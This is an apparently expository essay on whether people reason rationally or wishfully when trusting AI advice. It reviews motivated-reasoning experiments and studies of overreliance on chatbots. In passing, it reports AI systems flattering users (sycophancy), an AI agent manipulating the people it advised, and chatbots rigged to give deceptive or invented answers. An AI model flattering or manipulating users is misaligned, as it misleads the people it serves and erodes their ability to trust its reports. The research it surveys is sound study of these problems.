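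The results are less clear-cut than that conclusion suggests. The warnings lowered trust and perceived objectivity by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the first change is statistically significant, but the two aren't very different in size. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that 0.15 would be the smallest effect worth caring about. For people's sense of being in the right, the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to a reduction of 0.2. Even perfectly rational users should hardly change their conclusions if a warning hardly lowers their trust.

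A rational person might also keep believing what a discredited chatbot told her because the facts it mentioned may still be true. If it reminded her that her friend had cancelled on her twice before, learning that the chatbot flatters people doesn't change that. She needs to know what it left out, and a banner warning about flattery doesn't include that information.

More specific information may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed an AI agent's manipulative tactics to the people it was advising. Among the measures of trust, people's belief that the agent was acting in good faith fell the most. Even after the researchers told everyone the agent's real incentive, those who had seen its tactics exposed rated its advice about a third to a half of a standard deviation lower than the others did. These effects are larger than those of the banners,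 though people also find hidden manipulation easier to resent than agreement.

Some people notice sycophancy and don't mind it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, found that about 9.5% of discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy and about 10% were positive about it or related behaviour. Chandra and colleagues' warned user always discounts a chatbot that she catches agreeing too much, but people who enjoy the agreement may not.

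### Whether it is reasonable to assume that a chatbot is impartial

The trusting users in both models falsely assume that the chatbot chooses its evidence without regard to what they have said, but they reason perfectly from that assumption. Whether they are reasonable depends on whether they should have known the assumption was false.

A new user has some excuse for deferring to a chatbot. A thermometer or an encyclopedia gives the same answer whatever its reader hopes for, and a chatbot's reply doesn't show where it has left something out. Relying on an ordinary chatbot can also improve people's decisions despite its slant, as Conlon and Schwardmann found with their economic tasks. In those tasks, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after talking to the chatbot than less frequent users did. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the idea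 that regular use makes people more likely to get stuck in their own opinions.

Those results may seem to contradict the rule-discovery experiment, where an ordinary chatbot kept people stuck on their first guess. The findings may differ because users could recognise an argument against investing when Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot raised one. In the number game, by contrast, 8, 10, 12 fits both the wrong rule and the right one, so a player can't tell from it that a more useful sequence exists.

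The excuse weakens as people learn more about these systems. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that language models give a user's assertion too much weight as evidence. The models also revise their answers when given information from other sources, and they defer to users even when no approval is at stake. On this view, sycophancy is a by-product of a useful readiness to update. A buyer who mentions that the car has a new clutch wants the system to take that into account, but the same readiness can lead it to adjust to her opinion of the price. The AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* also reports that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is. Someone who knows this can no longer assume that an answer is independent of how she asked, and she can check by starting a new conversation and claiming to believe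 the opposite.

Experiments on flattering chatbots suggest that many people assume the chatbots are impartial. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* reports that participants in research by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering chatbots as fair and honest, and that chatbots that seemed objective influenced them more. The rational account predicts this, since evidence from an impartial source deserves more weight. Another result fits the account less well. Participants generally trusted advice more when they were told that a person, rather than a machine, had written it, but the advice influenced both groups about equally. If participants weighed advice by how much they trusted its source, the human label should have made it more influential, though they may instead have judged the arguments on their merits.

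The models show that a user can become sure of a falsehood without wanting to believe it, but they can't show that any actual user had no such wish. Cheng and colleagues note that people value thinking of themselves as good and honourable, which gives them a reason to seek validation. A wish could also affect the user's assumption that the system is impartial, which is built into the models, because someone who is pleased with an answer has little reason to ask whether a user with the opposite opinion would have got the opposite answer. One buyer may assume the system is impartial because it has served her well, and another because she likes its verdict, yet both will draw the same conclusion from the same paragraph. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change what a buyer wants without changing what she knows.

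## How experiments tell a wish from a prior belief

Few experiments change what people want while holding fixed what they know. Most compare people who already differ, and people who want different things usually believe different things too. Suppose the AI system had told two buyers that the car was overpriced, and both had ignored it. One badly wanted the car. The other had looked up prices for the same model and found this one cheap. The second buyer had good reason to think the system was wrong and the first may have had none, but an observer would see only two people rejecting unwelcome advice.

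Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, trace this problem back to a 1993 paper by Koehler. It comes up constantly in research on politics. In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans tend to disagree most when they are cognitively sophisticated, and some experiments suggest that clever people are better at defending what they want to believe. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, object that limitations in the design of those experiments make the results hard to interpret. The new evidence may simply contradict more of what a well-informed partisan already knew.

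In their own study, Tappin and colleagues compared what people believed after seeing evidence with what an unbiased user of Bayes' rule would have believed. They measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Analytic thinkers generally came closer to the unbiased answer, and there was little evidence that they strayed further from it in their party's direction than less analytic thinkers did. This counts against the idea that intelligence makes political bias worse, but it can't show that people's wishes had no effect on their beliefs.

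### How a wish can pass for a prior

Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, explains why. He models people who want their beliefs to be accurate but also want them to be pleasant. Let *qᵢ* be the probability that someone ought to give to possibility *i*, *pᵢ* the probability she does give it, and *vᵢ* how much she likes believing it. In the version set out in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs* (Little, 2022), she chooses the beliefs that maximise

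Σ *pᵢvᵢ* − Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

The first sum is larger when she gives more probability to pleasant possibilities. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as her beliefs move away from the ones she ought to have. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities adding up to one, gives

*pᵢ* = *qᵢe^vᵢ* / Σ *qⱼe^vⱼ*

So she multiplies each probability by a desire weight, *e^vᵢ*, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. By Bayes' rule, the probability she ought to have after seeing evidence is itself proportional to the likelihood, meaning how probable that evidence is if the possibility is true, times the prior. Therefore

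belief ∝ likelihood × prior × desire weight

The order of multiplication makes no difference, so we can combine the last two terms and call the result a prior.

Suppose the buyer has no reason to favour either answer, so that the odds of the price being fair are 1 to 1. She then gets evidence that is twice as likely if the car is overpriced, which halves the odds. She wants the price to be fair, with a desire weight of 3. Her odds are

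1 × ½ × 3 = 1.5

or 60%. Her neighbour has no interest in the car but began at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, because he knows the local market. The same evidence takes him to 3 × ½ = 1.5, which is also 60%. Without her wish, the buyer would have ended at 33%.

Asking her opinion beforehand wouldn't help. If the wish already affects her, she will say 75% and then drop to 60%, as Bayes' rule requires of someone who began at 75%. A second piece of evidence like the first would take both her and the neighbour to 43%. Little calls someone like the neighbour a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", and proves that everyone in his model has one, whatever evidence they see.

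Researchers therefore can't detect this kind of motivated reasoning by comparing how people with different loyalties or priors respond to information, or rule it out by showing that the responses fit Bayes' rule. This also limits what we can conclude from Tappin and colleagues' comparison if their unbiased benchmark starts from the beliefs people reported beforehand, because wishes may already have shaped those beliefs.

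The proof depends on the wish adding a fixed weight to the conclusion. If the wish instead changes how people treat evidence as it arrives, for example by making them skip unwelcome facts, an experiment may be able to detect it.

### Changing the wish or the order of the facts

Even a wish that normally stays fixed would show up if an experimenter could change it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the buyer will profit if the price is fair or if it is too high, and the second role gives her a desire weight of ⅓. Her odds that the price is fair would then be 1 × ½ × ⅓ = ⅙, a probability of about 14% instead of 60%. In a large experiment, different priors couldn't explain a gap that size, because the coin toss would give both groups much the same mix of priors.

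Researchers have randomly assigned people to sides in legal disputes and debating tournaments. Little cites this work as showing that such roles can change what people say they believe, even when they are paid for accurate answers. Party loyalty is harder to assign at random. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test must manipulate the wish itself, but argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly for politics.

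Little and Nunnari vary the order of the information instead. Under Bayes' rule, two facts lead to the same belief whichever comes first. But if one fact gives people a reason to want a certain conclusion, that wish can affect only how they read later facts.

Their first experiment asked 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans about six real ballot proposals, including a plan for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show participants either Democratic supporters and Republican opponents or the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the proposal, before or after seeing these endorsements.

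Several results looked like motivated reasoning. Participants rated an argument about 10 points higher out of 100 when it agreed with their initial opinion, and an endorsement from their own party influenced their votes more than twice as much as a favourable argument did. But someone who sincerely thinks her party supports better policies would respond the same way. The order of the information was a better test, and the endorsement had no more influence when it came first. Most estimates pointed slightly the other way, and they were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect.

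In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal and gave them four pieces of information about it, without any endorsements. When participants learned their side only after reading, those arguing for the proposal said they were about 7% more likely to vote for it than those arguing against it. When they knew their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. Everyone had the same information by the end, so knowing their side while they read must have affected what they took from it.

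Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics may be less common than people think and may arise mainly when people are arguing. Their result shows that a goal can bias how people read, but the goal may have been to argue well rather than to believe something pleasant. Someone preparing an argument has a practical reason to focus on facts she can use, whether or not she hopes her side is right. If preparing to argue has the same effect on people seeking advice, a buyer who asks an AI system for ways to persuade her husband may be more likely to persuade herself than one who only asks whether the price is fair.

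### Messages that say nothing about their source

People's wishes about one thing can also affect their trust in another. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* gives the example of a voter who favours a politician. How well she thinks he has performed depends partly on her view of the quality and bias of the newspapers that cover him, so she could protect her opinion of him by lowering her opinion of the newspapers.

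Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, used trust in a source to detect wishes. One of his questions gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked what it was in 2016, at the end of his presidency. Thaler assumed that Republicans would want the answer to be high and Democrats would want it to be low. The experiment then had three steps:

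1. Each participant guessed a figure that she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. This is the median of her beliefs.
2. She read a message saying that the answer was greater than her guess, or that it was less. A computer had picked the source at random. It was either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong.
3. Without knowing which source had sent the message, she rated the chance that it was True News, from 0 to 10 out of 10.

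Suppose a Republican guesses 55 per million and thinks the two sources are equally likely. The message "greater than 55" can reach her in two ways. Either the answer is higher and True News is reporting it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or the answer is lower and Fake News is lying, which also has a probability of 0.25. The chance that the message came from True News is therefore

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 50%

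which is what she thought before she read it. The message "less than 55" gives the same result. If she had started out 70% sure that the source was True News, either message would have left her at 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), which is still 70%. Someone who follows Bayes' rule can't learn anything about the source from either message, so if she trusts it more after a welcome one, her prior about the murder rate can't be the reason.

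A simpler experiment could not have separated wishes from prior beliefs. Suppose everyone had received the message that the murder rate rose under Obama. A Republican who was already 80% sure of that would put the chance that the message came from True News at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, and a Democrat who thought it 20% likely would put the chance at 20%. Their estimates would differ by 60 percentage points even if neither wished for a particular answer. Comparing the correct answer with each person's own median removes that difference.

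### What Thaler found

Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Of the 987 Americans who passed his checks, 627 preferred the Democratic Party and 270 the Republican Party. He left out most results for the other 90. The nine political topics included crime, refugees, climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination in hiring. Accurate guesses and ratings improved participants' chances of winning a $10 bonus.

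On average, participants put the chance that a message came from True News at about 62% when it favoured their party's view and 53% when it went against it, a difference of 9 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics and larger among people who felt more strongly about the parties. Ratings for neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between the two. Participants also trusted a message more when it implied that they had done better than other people on the quiz. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results.

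Participants even trusted Fake News more than True News on the political topics, by 6 points. This makes sense if people's wishes had already influenced their guesses. A Republican who wants the murder rate to be high will tend to guess too high. True News will then report that the rate is below her guess, which is unwelcome, while Fake News will report that it is above.

We can convert the 9-point gap into a desire weight. Ratings of 62% and 53% correspond to odds of about 1.6 and 1.1, a ratio of about 1.45. If a wish raises the odds for a welcome message by the same factor as it lowers them for an unwelcome one, that factor is the desire weight, and it equals the square root of 1.45, or about 1.2. A weight of 1.2 would take someone from 50% to about 55%, whereas the buyer's weight of 3 took her to 75%. This weight is a rough average over people who cared a lot about a topic and people who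 hardly cared, but it suggests that political wishes usually have a modest effect on trust in a single message.

Little and Nunnari found no effect of party loyalty, but their result and Thaler's can both be right. Thaler chose topics that the parties fight over, while Little and Nunnari needed proposals with support in both parties, which people may care less about. Thaler's messages also contained no other information that people could use to judge them. Little and Nunnari point out that information outside the laboratory rarely takes this artificial form, and a small bias may affect the outcome less when people are judging a real argument.

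### What the design has to assume

The calculation relies on participants reporting their true medians. People often confuse a median with an average, but the confusion shouldn't favour one party's messages unless participants' beliefs are lopsided. Thaler got similar results from guesses that lay exactly halfway between a participant's upper and lower bounds. He also found no sign that people gave false guesses to earn more points later.

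Hasty guesses are harder to rule out as an explanation. Suppose a Republican types 55 without much thought. When the message prompts her to reconsider, she remembers news reports about rising crime and decides that the answer is 60% likely to be above 55. She should now give a "greater than" message a 60% chance of being True News and a "less than" message a 40% chance, even if she has no wish for either answer. Thaler replies that participants spent about as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds). But this Republican would also spend the same time on both, so the timings don't exclude the explanation. The explanation does require first guesses to be systematically less partisan than second thoughts across most of the topics.

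Participants also have to understand the sources. If they thought that Fake News mixed true and false messages at random, they would still learn nothing from the messages. But someone who thought that Fake News was biased against her party would have good reason to distrust unwelcome messages. Thaler tested for this misunderstanding by asking half the participants for a second guess after the message. Those who had it should change their guesses more after a welcome message than after an unwelcome one they trusted equally. He found no significant difference, though some participants may still have misunderstood.

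The second guesses also give some evidence that participants were not merely expressing support for their party. A participant who only wanted to make a political statement could have done so with her first guess and would have had no reason to go further. But participants were more likely to follow a message with their second guess when the message favoured their party, apparently because they trusted it more.

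Little's proof implies a less obvious limitation. If the buyer's wish has a fixed weight, it has already affected the median she reports, so both messages will seem equally likely to her and she will pass Thaler's test. His experiment can detect only wishes that have a further effect when the news arrives. A person who treats welcome and unwelcome messages alike might still believe what she does because she wants to.

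Little and Nunnari acknowledge that their own test has the same limitation, and say that almost no design could detect a wish that affects only prior beliefs. They add that such a wish does less harm in the long run, because enough evidence will overcome it. Seven more pieces of evidence like the one against the car's price would lower the buyer's confidence from 60% to about 1%.

### Reading the evidence about AI

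The experiments so far concern politics, but people also have hopes and fears about AI that could affect how they read the accuracy figures that might correct their overtrust. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested this in two preregistered studies in Germany. The first, with 1,692 people, concerned parking permits. The second, with 2,464, concerned self-driving cars and predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend.

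Participants saw the results of an invented evaluation and said which of two options had done better. One version of the parking table contained these figures, apart from the percentages:

| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI system | 202 | 41 | 83% |

The clerks satisfied more people, but the AI system satisfied a larger share, so it did better. Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so the clerks did better. A control group saw the numbers labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", which shows how well people read such a table when they have no stake in the answer.

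Everyone had first filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. In the control group, these attitudes made no difference to how often people got the parking table right. When the labels mentioned AI, people chose the correct answer about 20 percentage points more often than the control group if their attitudes strongly favoured it, and more than 20 points less often if their attitudes strongly opposed it. The results for self-driving cars were similarly strong. For reoffending, unwelcome figures made people less accurate, but welcome ones didn't make them significantly more accurate.

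Opinions about whether the state should regulate AI more strictly had a much weaker influence. They made no significant difference for parking permits, and the slight effect for self-driving cars is hard to interpret because the control group showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. For reoffending, people whose views on regulation went against the correct answer were up to 15 points less likely to choose it.

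Hemesath and Tepe interpret the results as motivated reasoning. The control group does show that poor arithmetic doesn't explain all the errors. But the researchers measured people's attitudes rather than assigning them, and the questionnaire covered beliefs as well as feelings. Someone could get a negative score because AI makes her uncomfortable, which would make her want a certain result, or because she thinks AI makes mistakes, which is a prior belief.

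That matters most for the reoffending table, which used the same numbers as the parking table. Participants had to say, based on this information, which method they thought was more reliable. Even if psychiatrists and the AI system were equally reliable, a gap of at least five points would appear about one time in nine with samples of this size. Someone with good grounds to trust psychiatrists could reasonably still think them more reliable after seeing such weak evidence, but the researchers would have counted her answer as wrong.

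She has less of an excuse on the parking question, which was about whose processing had received better ratings. She could answer that from the table, whatever she knows about AI. A prior could still have affected how carefully people checked. Someone who expects clerks to do better may see 348 satisfied people against 202 and stop there, while someone who expects AI to do better may be puzzled enough to work out the proportions. People would be stopping early, as in Kruglanski's model, but an expectation can cause that as easily as a wish.

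Whether the cause is a wish or a prior belief, publishing accuracy figures would do less to correct overtrust if people with few misgivings about AI misread the figures that count against it. Some participants with few misgivings saw a table in which people had done better than the AI system. But the main results combine them with sceptics who saw the AI system do better, so they don't show how often each group misread the table.

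### Welcome news from an AI author

An AI system can also be the source of the news rather than its subject. In *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, Wischnewski and Krämer (2022) expected people to be more willing to accept unwelcome information from an AI author, because many people regard machines as objective. This is the machine heuristic that Sundar proposed.

The 477 participants, recruited online, each read a short article for or against gender-neutral language, a divisive subject in Germany. Some read that a journalist had written it, and others that a news algorithm had. A person had written both articles, with wording as similar as possible. Participants rated how accurate, authentic and believable the article was on a scale from 1 to 7. The analysis covered the 394 who had an opinion on the subject.

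People trusted the article more when they agreed with it, but the difference was smaller when they thought an algorithm had written it. In Wischnewski and Krämer's statistical model, the gap was about 1.4 points with a human author and 0.7 with an AI author, so the AI label seemed to halve the bias. It did this differently than they had predicted, by lowering trust in the welcome article without changing trust in the unwelcome one.

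People who thought machines were objective trusted the AI author more, relative to the human one, than people who didn't. But the gap didn't shrink any more for them, so the machine heuristic doesn't seem to explain why it shrank. Participants may have felt that a journalist who agreed with them was on their side and that an algorithm couldn't be. They may also have thought a journalist's agreement was better evidence, since a journalist would have considered the question and an algorithm might only have assembled sentences.

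The experiment can't separate those explanations or show that the original gap came from a wish. Someone who supports gender-neutral language presumably thinks the arguments against it are poor, so she has good reason to find an article containing them less accurate. The study also appeared before ChatGPT, and people may feel differently about a chatbot they talk to every day than about an unfamiliar "news algorithm".

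### Testing wishes with an AI adviser

Thaler's method could separate a wish from a prior when the source is an AI system. A researcher could show people a used car and ask each for a median estimate of its market value. Participants would then read that the true value was above or below their estimate. This message would come from one of two AI systems, one always right and the other always wrong, and participants would rate the chance that it came from the accurate one. Another group would get the same messages from two human dealers, to show whether wishes matter more or less when the source is AI.

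The researcher could assign people's wishes by coin toss instead of inferring them from the party they support. Half the participants would receive a bonus if the car was worth more than they had guessed, and the other half if it was worth less. Everyone would also earn money for accurate ratings. The researcher would have to announce the bonus only after the first estimate, because knowing about it earlier might influence people's guesses, and the median would then already include the effect of a fixed wish. Random assignment would also deal with hasty guesses, because second thoughts about the car would be equally likely to help either group.

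People probably wouldn't trust the AI systems and the dealers equally at first. Neither message should change a reasonable person's trust, however high it starts, so this difference wouldn't create a false sign of wishful thinking. But it would distort a comparison in percentage points. With a desire weight of 1.2, someone who starts at 50% would rate a welcome message at about 55% and an unwelcome one at about 45%, a gap of 9 points. Someone who starts at 90% would rate them at about 92% and 88%, a gap of 3 points. To avoid wrongly concluding that wishes matter less with AI, the researcher would have to compare odds or tell everyone that the two sources are equally likely.

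Participants would also need to believe that the AI systems have no information about what they want to hear. Suppose a participant suspects that the bad system always sends the welcome message rather than the false one. The good system sends a welcome message half the time, so if she thinks the two systems are equally likely, the chance that a welcome message came from the good one is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or 33%. An unwelcome message could only have come from the good system. If she reasoned well, she would trust unwelcome news more, which could hide any tendency to trust welcome news because she wants it to be true.

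Adding a paragraph of reasons to some of the messages would test the appearance account too. If appearances increase people's trust, the paragraph should do so for welcome and unwelcome messages alike. But the paragraphs from both systems would have to be equally good, and participants would have to know this. Otherwise, a rise in trust might be sensible. An experiment with such bare messages would be very different from an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, where the reasons, the user's opinion and the chatbot's tendency to please occur together.

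## Whether people defer too much, and what makes them question advice

Thaler's method could show whether wishful thinking makes people trust an AI system more, but not whether they trust it too much. Psychologists were arguing about the second question long before chatbots existed, and for most of that time they worried that people trusted machines too little.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

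In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that simple statistical formulas predicted better than clinical experts, and the experts responded with disbelief. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named a related kind of distrust "algorithm aversion". Their participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and either their own or another participant's. After seeing the algorithm make mistakes, they became less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average. They were more forgiving of people's mistakes.

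*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite preference. In the first of its six experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw the figure 163 pounds as advice (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the figure when told it came from an algorithm, but only 30% when told it came from people. Forecasts about hit songs and romantic attraction produced similar results. Other researchers, asked to predict one of these results, expected people to prefer human advice.

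Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, Dietvorst's participants chose the algorithm more often than a person when they hadn't seen it make mistakes. His work therefore wasn't evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, though later papers often cited it that way. Algorithm appreciation, in turn, weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who make forecasts for a living also gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

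People can prefer an algorithm to a person without overtrusting it. Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally move their estimate halfway towards it, but people usually move only about a third of the way. The average of 415 guesses should get more weight than one person's guess, so even the participants who moved 45% of the way probably trusted it too little.

Later reviewers haven't settled whether people prefer advice from algorithms or from humans. In the review described earlier, Yasseri and colleagues found that the preference depends on the task and on whether people have seen the algorithm fail. Seeing failures matters for chatbots because a user who can't check an answer may never find out that it was wrong. A chatbot also gives reasons for its answers, whereas the figure of 163 pounds came without any.

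### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Tappin and colleagues had used to measure analytic thinking. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think it costs 10, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

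In the first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles in a laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, and briefly explain each answer. About half of its answers were wrong.

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. If we include the puzzles that people chose to solve without help, they followed wrong advice on about 42% of the puzzles where the chatbot would have given it (52.8% × 79.8%).

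Even 42% overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves. Someone who thinks "10 cents" and then gets the same answer from the chatbot hasn't given up a better one. A comparison with people who worked alone is more informative. They got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while people with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and right advice raised it by about 25. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so people with access to it got about 51% right overall, slightly more than people without it.

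The confidence of people with the chatbot rose more than their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their confidence at 77 on average, compared with 65 for people who worked alone. Confidence wasn't significantly lower among those whose chatbot had more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep reasoning about it, as they might with a calculator. Across their three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer 7.1% of the time.

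The researchers count the whole 73.2% as surrender, but they didn't record how people reached their answers. Someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem and still fell for the tempting answer would count as having surrendered. The fall in accuracy shows that some people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right, but the experiments can't show how many of the rest had stopped thinking.

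### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

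The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained mostly on online text would tend to invent them. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. For example, Monica drives a Toyota in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but the model answered that she drives a 2007 Fiat 500 and called it "a notable part of her character's practical and resourceful nature".

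In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. The model had sometimes failed to respond, so for a replication the researchers showed people wrong answers they had saved earlier. In that replication, the share of declined questions fell from 44% to 3%.

The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

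| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, average accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Only the third experiment measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI when no money was at stake.

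These figures don't measure how much harm AI does in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions that the model would get wrong. When they put the same questions to newer systems (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), all three failed on Monica's car but were often right about the other details. People who switch from "I don't know" to a right answer become more accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people would say "I don't know" so rarely with a system that was usually right.

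The experiments show that participants had little sense of which questions the model couldn't answer. In ordinary use, most answers may be right, but a person who responds to the few invented ones as the participants did will be just as wrong and just as confident about them.

### A bias or a sensible guess

Whether it is reasonable to defer depends on what a person has reason to believe about the source, as the earlier calculation about the mechanic showed. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool, since the tool was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and most people's experience of AI systems comes from questions that these systems answer much better.

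Under the payment rule, a right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, so answering made money on average whenever the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. In the third experiment, participants who had AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 on average. If they thought each answer was about 74% likely to be right, it made sense to answer, and their mistake was trusting the AI's answers that much rather than refusing to say "I don't know". Participants without AI seem to have declined too rarely, since their average confidence was 38 but they declined only 21% of the questions.

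In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people had better grounds for trust. Participants answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant, which substantially improved their accuracy. In the last round, the researchers secretly replaced it with one that gave deceptive answers. Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy dropped to around 20%, while confidence stayed fairly stable across the experiment. These people had just used a good assistant and had no sign that it had changed, so it was reasonable for them to keep trusting it.

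In the film experiments, people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up right answers. This is harder to explain as sensible guessing, because a viewer who clearly remembers the uniforms has evidence that the model may lack, just as the buyer would if she had seen the seller tamper with the odometer.

In the fourth experiment, money also made people ask for the AI's answer less often: for 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. If they had considered the AI their best source, they should have consulted it at least as often when being right was worth more, since asking was free. They may have suspected that their own memory was better but not bothered to use it when no money was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked the answers up elsewhere. But money didn't make people without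 AI any more accurate in the last two experiments, so it evidently didn't lead many people to look answers up.

Carelessness of this kind explains only part of the deference. In the last two experiments, access to the AI lowered people's accuracy by 17 to 20 percentage points when no money was at stake, and by 11 to 13 points when they could win or lose 10 cents. The money therefore reduced the drop by about a third. Larger sums might have reduced it further, but many participants probably believed what they read.

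Shaw and Nave's puzzles pose a different problem for the rational account, because people could check the chatbot's answers without knowing how accurate it was. Adding 10 cents to $1.10 takes a few seconds. But checking is only worthwhile if they suspect a mistake, and an answer that matches their first thought gives them little reason to suspect one. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a better judge can be the best policy.

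Researchers therefore disagree about what is wrong with automation bias partly because they have different faults in mind. If the fault is inaccuracy, Shaw and Nave's participants did little wrong, because the chatbot helped them slightly on average. But if people are at fault when they fail to use evidence they already had, those who had seen the film and abandoned a good memory of it made an error, while those who had never seen it did not.

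Deferring may also do harm that only shows up later. Shaw and Nave cite research by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which suggests that doctors who regularly use AI to look for growths in patients' bowels may become worse at finding them without it. That would be a reason to keep practising a task unaided even when an AI system is nearly always right. The research was observational, however, so something other than the AI could have caused the decline.

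These experiments offer little support for the wish account. Few people care what colour a cartoon turtle is, though they may dislike admitting ignorance. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of appearances, since no group received the answer without the model's fluent wording.

### Ignoring information that is usually right

In other settings, people defer too little. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants rarely followed a score even though they had read that it was 95% accurate. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, found similar resistance in a quiz about the news. They recruited 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the UK in 2023. The 16 questions mostly concerned immigration, climate change, global inequality and disputed matters of science and public health. For example, British participants had to say whether more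 than 20% of the UK population was Muslim according to the latest census (the correct answer is no).

Participants then took the quiz again. This time, they saw their first answer to each question and a report of the correct one, and the researchers told them that each report had a 75% chance of being right. Every question had two answers, and people had got only about half of the questions right, so by the same calculation as for the mechanic, a report that contradicted someone's answer was right about three times in four. But people changed only 31% of the answers that a report contradicted. Their average score rose from 51% to 58%, whereas copying every report would have raised it to about 75%.

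People therefore relied too little on a source that was right three-quarters of the time and too much on one that was almost always wrong. Possible reasons for the difference are that the quiz participants had already committed to an answer, knew the report's error rate, and were given no reasons to support the report. Many of them also had opinions on the quiz subjects, whereas few people have opinions about film costumes.

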